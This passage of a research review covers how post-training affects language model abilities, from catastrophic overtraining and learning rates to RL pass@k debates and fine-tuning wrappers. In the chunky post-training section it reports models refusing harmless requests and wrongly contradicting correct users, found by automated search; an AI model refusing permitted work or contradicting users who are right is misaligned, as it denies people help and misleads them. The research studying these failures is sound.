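Other results in the study are mixed. Tuning on one dataset about whether a sentence follows from another improved scores on other datasets of that kind, but tuning on one paraphrase dataset lowered scores on other paraphrase datasets. When Sun and Dredze varied the prompt format, tuned versions of early checkpoints did well only with the format used in the tuning data, while tuned versions of later checkpoints did about as well with an ordinary written instruction. This drop in dependence on the tuning format with more pretraining is encouraging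 for assistants, whose base models have had far more pretraining than these.

### Longer pretraining, more damage

More pretraining may also make models perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B on the same set of assistant dialogues. Later checkpoints did better on every test before tuning, but after tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as a model with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

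A decline of two or three per cent is small to be called "catastrophic", but its direction is surprising, since a better base model became a worse assistant. The researchers did not see the reversal in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The small model's decline began at about 2,500, so the larger models may not have been trained for long enough to show one. Sun and Dredze, who used the same small model, found that the benefit of tuning grew with more pretraining and then levelled off.

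To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also hurt these predictions more in models that had trained longer. Choosing the best learning rate for each model avoided the problem on some tasks but not on others, because a rate low enough to protect the old abilities could be too low for the model to learn the new task well.

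They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If feature n has strength σ_n, the weight matrices are d × d and the noise has variance γ², then learning that feature changes the expected loss after noise by about

−σ_n² + 2dγ²·σ_n.

The first term is the improvement from learning the feature. The second is the extra damage that noise can do once the model has it. If 2dγ² = 1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Since the model learns strong features first, more training improves the disturbed model up to some point and then makes it worse. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the tuning task differs enough from pretraining. Penalising large changes to the weights delays the turning point, but the model then learns the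 new task less well.

### Learning rates as a cause and a remedy

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining makes models fragile, so the number of tokens may not be the cause. Because developers usually lower the rate in this way, the last checkpoints of a public model differ from earlier ones in both learning rate and token count.

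The argument rests on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from a minimum. Near a minimum with sharpness λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time and training cannot settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharp minima, and lowering the rate allows it to settle in one, where the same fine-tuning step does more damage than it would in a flatter minimum.

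Two open models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, make a useful test because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. It stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. The amount that SmolLM3 forgot after tuning jumped at the same point. This is good evidence against blaming the token count alone, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. The small models of Springer and colleagues complicate the story, because their learning rates all fell to zero and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. (A longer run also spends more steps at low rates, so the two findings may be compatible.)

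The learning rate during tuning also affects how much general ability a model loses. Rofin and colleagues tuned four base models of about a billion parameters on assistant dialogues and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Runs with higher learning rates did worse on six general tests, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the base model. Every model lost some general ability, even at low rates. The researchers recommend using the lowest rate that still gives good results on the tuning task.

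A developer can also act earlier, by skipping the final learning rate decay in pretraining. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with and without this decay and gave them all the same SFT data. At 8 billion parameters, before SFT, the model without decay averaged 0.8 points below the best model with decay. After SFT, it averaged 1.1 points above the best one. At one billion parameters, it went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead. The tests before SFT were different from those after it, so these figures compare pretraining recipes and don't give a Δ for either model.

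*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that the best base model was not always the best after tuning. Across nine pretrained one-billion-parameter models, more weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, led to better results after tuning at each learning rate.

These gains are small, and so are most of the models, but the results suggest that the damage depends on choices developers can change. The experiments also concern SFT, and RL seems to cause less forgetting.

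### Chunky post-training

A model can also behave worse on unfamiliar inputs without having lost any feature or skill. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each with its own purpose, such as teaching the model to write code, refuse requests or correct users. Each dataset also has accidental patterns of wording and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to use these patterns as cues for how to behave, and then apply the wrong behaviour when a cue appears elsewhere.

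When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Marks and colleagues attribute a similar answer from the same model to a badly simulated character. Murray and colleagues suspect a cue in the phrasing, and they tested many ways of asking about 2+5=7. Haiku wrongly said no in all 20 runs of "Is 2+5=7?" and of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but in none of the 20 runs of "2+5=7?" or of "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It is hard to see why a badly simulated character would be so sensitive to wording. But Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wordings, and Anthropic's training data are not public, so the cue remains a guess.

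To find such failures systematically, they built a search program called SURF, which needs only a model's answers. The user describes a fault, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF has a long list of prompt attributes, for example that the question concerns physics or limits the answer to yes or no. In each round it combines up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them, usually for a total of 360 prompts. The model under test answers them all, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a the weight

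w(a) = the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have attribute a.

In the next round it draws attributes in proportion to these weights, so the search moves towards combinations that produce the fault. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel and took the best prompts from all of them. The table gives the percentage of 75 search results in which each model actually showed the fault.

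| Model | Needless code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

These figures describe prompts that SURF searched for, so they don't show how often the models fail on ordinary prompts. A figure of 100 means that SURF filled its list with harmless requests that the model refused, which could happen even with a model that seldom refuses anything. A low figure can mean that the fault is rare or that the search went badly. The companies have also released newer models since. Still, the failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues rewrote the top prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 answers to every version.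 The models typically failed tens of per cent of the time, only slightly less often than on the original prompts.

### Tracing a failure to its data

A second program, TURF, searches the tuning data for the cause, so it works only on models whose data is public. Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose SFT set has about 940,000 examples. A language model first lists ten attributes of each training prompt and ten of each answer. Given a bad answer, TURF identifies the attributes that make it bad and finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data. It then counts the kinds of prompts those training answers came from. The suspected cue is whichever attribute of the failing prompt has the highest count.

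For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a user asks a non-technical question in formal language. TURF found elaborate vocabulary in the prompts behind 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

A correlation like this doesn't show that the data caused the behaviour, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. One of Tülu 3's datasets, with about 11,000 prompts, teaches the model to push back against users. About 250 of the prompts ask when a person invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correct the mistake. The finished model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers varied the number of these examples and added others in which the attribution was true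 and the answer accepted it. The model rejected fewer true facts when they either removed false attributions or added true ones, and it still rejected over 90% of the false ones. This is the best causal evidence in the study, and it suggests a simple remedy, at least for developers who know which cue to look for.

Such cues can also lower test scores. When Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not had Tülu's tuning, hardly changed. A comparison with Tülu 3's own base model, Llama 3.1, would be more direct, but the result does suggest that the tuning data caused the drop. Tülu 3 had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, so a tester who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude that it had become worse at logic.

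Using a larger model or adding later training stages does not reliably remove these habits. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had learned the cues being tested, and the smallest had learned them most consistently. Preference training and RL strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which.

Adding text before the question helped more. Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures that SURF could find in Claude models. Tülu 3 was less likely to reject a true fact when ten of its training examples were placed before the question, even though those examples rebut a false attribution. The model had apparently learned to rebut short, standalone questions, which a longer conversation did not resemble. This kind of failure is therefore worst on prompts that look very similar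 to the tuning data but call for a different answer, and it can become less common as the input becomes less familiar.

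## The view that fine-tuning makes models generalise better

Few people doubt that post-training makes models better at following instructions, even on subjects the tuning data barely touch. Supporters of the improvement view claim more than this. They think post-training can also produce abilities that the base model lacks, and that these carry over to unfamiliar inputs. (They also point to RL on games whose rules change between training and testing, and to good character traits that spread to new situations.)

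### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

The best early evidence came from experiments that kept whole types of task out of the tuning data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues did this with a Google model called FLAN. They rewrote about 60 existing language datasets as plain instructions and sorted them into clusters such as translation, sentiment and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). To test inference, they tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model without the inference datasets, then gave it inference problems with no worked examples. They repeated this with other clusters. The tuned model usually beat its base model, and it beat the larger GPT-3, which was also given no examples, on 20 of 25 datasets.

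Δ was therefore positive on task types the tuning data did not contain. But tuning helped little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which a base model does anyway, and it lowered held-out scores in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used the same design on T0, which had only 11 billion parameters. T0 did better than its base model on the held-out task types, and often better than GPT-3. In 2022 Google researchers extended the tuning data to 1,836 tasks and found that most of the improvement came from the first 282.

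*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives less formal evidence of the same effect, based on a small number of examples. Over 96% of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English and little of it concerned code, but the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. It sometimes replied in English to a request in another language. GPT-3, the base model, could also do such tasks but needed more careful prompting.

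Comparisons of FLAN and T0 with base models, when made without worked examples, partly measure whether a model treats the prompt as a task, since a base model given a bare instruction may continue it as a web page. Bigoulaeva and colleagues later included examples in the base model's prompt. On six unusual tasks outside the tuning data, no tuned model solved one that the base model could not. The early gains were real for anyone who wants to type a request and get an answer, but they are weak evidence of new ability.

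### Arithmetic problems of controlled length

To test whether post-training can add ability, researchers need to know what the base model was already trained on, which they don't for ordinary models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, solved this by training small models from scratch on generated arithmetic problems. Each problem describes a set of related quantities, such as the numbers of different kinds of schools in several cities, and asks for one of them. Difficulty is measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate step is also correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

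They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Then they trained copies of it with RL on about 200,000 samples each, drawn from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20.

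RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations extended the model's ability, raising pass@128 both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither pretraining nor RL had covered. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which range of problems it trained on. Surprisingly, training on 11 to 14 operations also raised the probability of correct solutions to the longest problems more than training on 17 to 20 did.

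The explanation lies in how this kind of RL learns. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and compares them with one another. If all the answers fail or all succeed, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. With six answers per problem and a probability p of success on each, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that six attempts include both a success and a failure is 0.6% at p = 0.001, 88% at p = 0.3 and 6% at p = 0.99. Accordingly, the reward rose steadily during training on problems with 9 to 12 and 11 to 14 operations, and levelled off early on the easiest and hardest ranges. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence" and advise developers to choose problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves.

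Whether the longer solutions are a new ability is debatable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, which makes long problems solvable. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it solves an n-step problem with probability qⁿ. On a 20-step problem, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts at q = 0.6 and about once in eight at q = 0.9. Given 128 attempts, it would almost certainly fail in the first case and succeed in the second, although only the reliability of a familiar step has changed. A supporter of the selection view could accept all of this, but whether the result counts as a new ability hardly matters to someone who wants the 20-step problem solved.

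Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining problems that had 8 to 10 operations. RL helped most when this share was 20%, raising pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. With a larger share, both the base model and the RL-trained model did better, but RL accounted for less of the final performance.

Ordinary text prediction on the same 11-to-14-operation problems was competitive with RL. With equal compute, text prediction followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. More text prediction worked better for problems with 11 to 14 operations, while more RL worked better for those with 15 to 20. With large enough budgets, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, so it seems to add something there that more text prediction on worked solutions does not.

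A related experiment is relevant to InstructGPT's success with other languages. The generator can set the same arithmetic in a zoo or in a school. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on zoo problems of every length but only two-operation school problems, then ran RL on equal numbers of both. When school problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL did not extend the model's skill to longer school problems. At 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

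The RL data mattered less when pretraining had covered the subject better. In another version, pretraining included school problems of every length, though they were still only 0.1% of the data, and RL on zoo problems alone then improved the model's performance on school problems. When pretraining included only two-operation school problems, RL had to include school problems too. Raising their share of the RL data to about 10% increased pass@128 on school problems by over 76 points. GPT-3's pretraining data contained plenty of French and code, which may be why InstructGPT needed so little of either in its tuning data.

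The study uses only tiny models and one family of templated problems, and the problems it treats as new combine the same four operations as the old ones. It shows that RL can produce longer chains of known steps, but leaves open whether RL can produce a new kind of step.

### Why base models can overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence against the view that RL gives models new abilities comes from a study of released models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. For maths, they used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and versions that other groups had trained directly from them with RL. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark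 as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128.

An invented test of 100 problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves 60 ordinary problems with probability 0.4 per attempt and 40 hard ones with probability 0.02. RL raises the first figure to 0.8. It also raises the chance of success to 0.1 on 20 of the hard problems, but on the other 20 it makes the model so committed to a wrong approach that the chance falls to zero. For the base model, the expected number solved within k attempts is

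60·(1 − 0.6ᵏ) + 40·(1 − 0.98ᵏ),

and for the RL model it is

60·(1 − 0.2ᵏ) + 20·(1 − 0.9ᵏ).

| Attempts (k) | Base model solves | RL model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 55 | 67 |
| 16 | 71 | 76 |
| 64 | 89 | 80 |
| 256 | 99.8 | 80 |

The curves cross at k = 33. RL more than doubled the average success rate on the hard problems, from 2% to 5%, but the model could solve fewer of them given many attempts. This happened because, for the same average success rate, pass@k is higher when success is spread evenly across problems. The first few percentage points of success on a problem raise its pass@256 a great deal, and further points add almost nothing.

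On a single problem, the pass@k curves of the base and RL-trained models can't cross, because the model with the higher chance of success per attempt is ahead at every k. If the curves cross on a whole benchmark, RL must have made some problems harder for the model and others easier. Yue and colleagues found that after RL, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low but positive rates, and more had a rate of zero. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

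The researchers checked several explanations other than a loss of ability. Models can reach correct maths answers by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school maths set. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23. In programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass a set of unit tests, the starting models also overtook the RL models when given enough attempts. However, those starting models had already had some instruction tuning. Sampling more randomly from the RL model narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

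Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what the RL model can do, partly because the RL model's solutions are quite probable under the base model. They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is a weak test of whether the base model would ever write such a solution. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one clever step, and the base model gives the token that starts this step a one-in-a-million chance. The solution's perplexity would be only about 1.4% higher than if that token were certain. They also measured perplexity on just two problems. Their finding that the RL model solved almost no competition problems that the base model couldn't solve is much better support.

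Yue and colleagues also found a clear case in which post-training did extend ability. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained by SFT on R1's written reasoning. It scored well above its base model at every k. SFT on a stronger model's work gives the model information from outside, whereas RL usually trains it only on its own attempts and a reward for each.

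### Longer training and newer results

Zhang and colleagues think their results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. They argue that standard maths and programming problems resemble much of the pretraining data, so RL has little left to add at large k, as with the 2-to-10-operation problems. They also cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models learned through RL to combine functions in ways that the base model could not. This explanation is plausible but hard to verify for the released models, because only their developers can search the pretraining data.

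Another possibility is that the RL runs were too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would put the trained model permanently ahead. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that it does, but *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) still lists their claim as one side of an open debate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the striking gains in *ProRL* came on synthetic reasoning tasks where the starting model was very weak, which again suggests that room for improvement matters as much as the length of training. The starting model was also already distilled, so *ProRL* compares two stages of post-training.

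*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through an RL run. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. The model stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains as training continued. A flat or falling pass@256 can therefore hide newly solvable problems. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256. Sampling the base model another 256 times on each problem would show how many.

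A second experiment in the same study is less open to this doubt. The researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight of its sampled answers had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This need not conflict with the poor results Zhang and colleagues got on problems that were too hard, because a model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

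The gains are easier to get with help from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find the problems at the limit of what a model can solve, has a teacher give guidance on those problems and the ones just beyond, and then runs RL to consolidate what the model has learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This shows that post-training as a whole need not be bounded by the base model. However, the teacher makes the method partly distillation, so the result does not refute the claim that RL on a model's own attempts is bounded in this way.

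*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defends a version of that claim. It argues that without exploration from outside, RL mostly reweights solutions the model already samples, and that on hard problems it can settle on a wrong approach because a small sample happened to favour it. The study proposes training differently on easy problems, where it helps to commit to the best approach, and hard ones, where the model needs to keep trying different approaches. On this account, the usual training method is partly responsible for the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured.

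Clay and colleagues attribute the limit to all-or-nothing rewards. Besides their film quotation, they tried a competition problem about counting pairs of integers, where a second language model gave partial credit for each of five steps towards the answer. This is a fair way to train a model, but the reward contains much of the solution, so it again supplies information that the model did not find for itself.

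The 2026 results make a strict ceiling look unlikely, but they also give little reason to expect ordinary RL to raise ability everywhere, because a model can gain the ability to solve some problems and lose it for others in the same run. Someone who can easily check hundreds of answers may do better with the base model, at least on the maths and programming tests that Yue and colleagues used.

### Chess puzzles and unfamiliar ciphers

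Marks and colleagues describe mixed evidence from two studies on whether fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models had difficulty with rare ciphers, which suggests that fine-tuning has trouble building a skill from nothing. Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small chess models that appeared to acquire a new ability from scratch.

An ability that appears after fine-tuning may already have been present in some form in the base model, even if the base model failed at the task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one. In both cases, the model can start from the same score without examples and improve with more data. The paper proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task training stores in the weights. Elicitation should need few,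 since the model only has to learn which of its existing abilities to use.

Counting trained parameters is a cruder version of the same idea. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Like the short programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, such small changes suggest that the base model already had most of the ability.

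Chess seems to require training more parameters. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. Puzzle accuracy was 32.1% at rank 16, 38.8% at rank 64 and 40.9% with full fine-tuning. The researchers infer that chess puzzles require new knowledge. The gain from rank 64 to full fine-tuning is too small to show much. The gain from rank 16 to rank 64 is stronger evidence, because even rank 16 normally means training millions of parameters in a model of several billion, far more than the elicitation study needed. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet measured how accuracy changes across the full range of trained parameter counts for both chess and an ordinary skill in the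 same model.

SFT followed by RL can make a model much better at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* starts from Qwen2.5 7B, which struggles at chess, trains it on specially written examples and then runs RL on chess tasks that a program can check. RL improved the quality of the model's moves and, as a side effect, made it hallucinate less. The finished model beat leading open reasoning models at chess. The examples presumably taught it a good deal before RL began, so this is stronger evidence for post-training as a whole than for RL alone.

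The web also contains many chess games annotated move by move, but very little text in unusual ciphers. When the only school problems Zhang and colleagues included in pretraining were two-operation ones, RL could build on them if they made up 1% of the data but not if they made up 0.1%. A similar threshold might explain why models learned chess but struggled with ciphers. If so, the chess models were building on chess they had seen in pretraining. Removing chess from a small model's pretraining data and repeating the fine-tuning could test this.

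## Whether fine-tuning removes pretrained machinery: controlled tests

Chess puzzles and ciphers test whether post-training can add abilities. A separate question is what happens to abilities that a base model already has but post-training does not use. People sometimes say that fine-tuning "prunes" these abilities, which can mean very different things.

Researchers prune a model when they delete weights or neurons to find out what those parts did. This is only a test, and it implies nothing about the effects of training. When people say that training itself prunes an ability, they may mean that the machinery is intact but the model no longer uses it, or that training has overwritten it. These two claims about training predict different results:

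| | Intact but unused | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Old behaviour can return under some prompts | The ability is missing under every prompt |
| Signals inside the network | The old result is still there | The old result is gone |
| Retraining | The ability returns quickly | It takes about as long as in a model that never had it |
| Deleting a few neurons | The ability may return | The ability cannot return |

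The last row holds because deletion only takes things away. If a model can count again after losing ten neurons, the machinery for counting must have survived somewhere else in the network. (Partial damage is also possible, and would give results between the two columns.)

### Models whose abilities are known in advance

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary language model can do, so it is hard to tell which abilities survive fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they knew. They made some with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into the weights of a neural network. Their main program counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. They trained other models, with about three million weights each, on strings generated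 by an artificial probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). Tokens at the start of each string named a task, such as counting a certain letter.

They define a capability by what an observer could read from the model's internals. An input x has two parts: x_i, which identifies the task, and x_d, the data to work on. The model M has capability C if, at some layer l, a simple linear readout gives the correct result for every input in the domain that calls for C:

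Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

A model can therefore have a capability that never shows in its answers. Fine-tuning may add a function g, so that the model outputs g(f_C(x_d)). If some g gives the right answer on every input of the new task, the capability is strongly relevant to that task. If g works on the tuning examples but not on the task as a whole, the capability is weakly relevant. In the weak case, Jain and colleagues could often trace g to a few components late in the network, and they call this g a wrapper.

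Suppose researchers tune the compiled model, which counts a's, to count b's instead, and every tuning string has two more b's than a's. The model can fit these data perfectly by still counting a's and adding 2.

| String | Base model's answer | Tuned model's answer | Correct count of b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a's, five b's (like the tuning data) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Three a's, one b (unfamiliar) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

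The wrong answer in the second row comes from the wrapper, which adds 2 to the number of a's whether or not the string resembles the tuning data. Tuning could not have destroyed machinery for counting b's, because the compiled model never had any. The a-counter still works, since the model has to find three a's to answer 5. Without the wrapper the model would answer 3, which is also the wrong number of b's, so on the new task tuning neither helped nor hurt the model relative to its base on unfamiliar strings (Δ = 0). Tuning did hurt the old task, because a user who wants the number of a's now gets 5 instead of 3.

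In this experiment, Jain and colleagues varied the learning rate and the share of correlated strings in the tuning data. The table gives the percentage of correct b-counts on test strings without the correlation.

| Correlated tuning strings | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| 50% | 100 | 95.9 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 100 | 39.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
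| 100% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The models in the bottom row got 94% to 100% right when the test strings had the correlation. Their very low scores without it are evidence of a wrapper. A model that had lost the ability to count and was guessing would sometimes be right by luck, but one that always adds the same number is wrong whenever the difference between the letters is any other number.

At low learning rates, the models could not learn to look for b's even when no string had the correlation. When half the strings had it, they presumably learned the shortcut because it was the only improvement they could make. At the highest rate, the model learned to count b's properly even when only 10% of the strings lacked the correlation.

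### Deleting neurons, reading signals and retraining

Jain and colleagues used the models trained on the grammar to vary how much the base model already knew about the new task. Questions about counting b's made up 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting questions in pretraining. The researchers then tuned the models to count b's. Correlated strings had one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly on them by counting the a's and adding one. When questions about b's had been rare in pretraining, the tuned model did well mainly on correlated strings. When they had been common, it usually counted the b's instead of relying on the correlation, provided that at least some tuning strings lacked it.

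To look for wrappers, the researchers calculated a score for each weight w_i from the loss L on the old task, counting a's:

s_i = w_i · ∂L/∂w_i.

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −s_i, so deleting the weights with the highest scores should help the old task most. In the grammar models tuned at a low learning rate after little pretraining on b's, deleting 5 to 15 whole neurons was enough to bring back the counting of a's, but it also reduced performance on the tuning task. In a compiled model tuned on correlated strings, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on counting a's by more than 60%.

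The researchers chose these neurons because removing them should help the old task, so some improvement is expected. But this kind of search cannot create a counter that the model lacks. They also checked that the pruned compiled models still gave a range of answers, so the gain is unlikely to have come from repeating one common number.

Next, they trained a linear probe on each layer's output to predict the number of a's. It usually did about as well as in the untuned model, except after tuning at the higher of two learning rates when the base model had little training on b's. Fine-tuning would be expected to preserve the count of a's when the wrapper uses it, so in a more demanding test they trained the model to give the number of b's when the instruction asked for a's. The researchers could still usually read the number of a's from the network.

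Jain and colleagues got more varied results when they retrained tuned models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If pretraining had included many questions about b's, the model could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had included few, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned only to count b's in pretraining needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The fast recovery is good evidence that the old machinery survived. The slower recovery is weaker evidence, because retraining could also take a third fewer steps if the old counter was damaged and had to be repaired.

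Jain and colleagues repeated some of this with 91-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories. These models could write a story with a plot twist when instructed to. The researchers tried to remove this ability by fine-tuning on stories without twists, on such stories falsely labeled "twist", or on stories that had foreshadowing but were labeled "twist" instead. Then they retrained the models to write twists. A control model had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist.

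| Retraining steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tuned models (range) | 12–69 | 44–88 | 50–81 | 75–94 |
| Control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

These percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories, in which case the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories. Some of the tuned models also still wrote many twists before any retraining, so tuning had hardly suppressed the behaviour in them. The loss is a better measure. On stories with twists, the tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes also detected twists in the tuned models almost as well as in the original model, and better than in the control.

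### A different prompt can bring an ability back

In one of the grammar experiments, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three different tokens that all meant "count". The first appeared in questions about any letter, and the other two only in questions about a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the first token. Afterwards, it failed to count a's when prompted with that token, but counted them perfectly with either of the others, as long as pretraining had included enough questions about b's. The fine-tuning data never contained those two tokens, so the model still behaved like its base model when prompted with them.

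Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an explanation of this sort for ordinary language models in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). Before a model can do a task, it has to infer from the prompt which task it faces, and tuning can change that inference without changing the skill. If t stands for a possible task, the chance of an answer y to a prompt x is

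P(y | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) · P(y | x, t).

Suppose a prompt contains five worked examples of an odd pattern (the figures here are invented). The base model has a 0.9 probability of treating the prompt as a pattern to continue, and when it does, it gets the pattern right 95% of the time, so it scores about 86%. After tuning on questions and instructions, the probability falls to 0.2, and the model otherwise writes a helpful explanation of the examples. Its score drops to 19%, even though it is still as good at continuing patterns as before. A prompt that looks less like an instruction could restore most of the score. According to Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Kotha and colleagues found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

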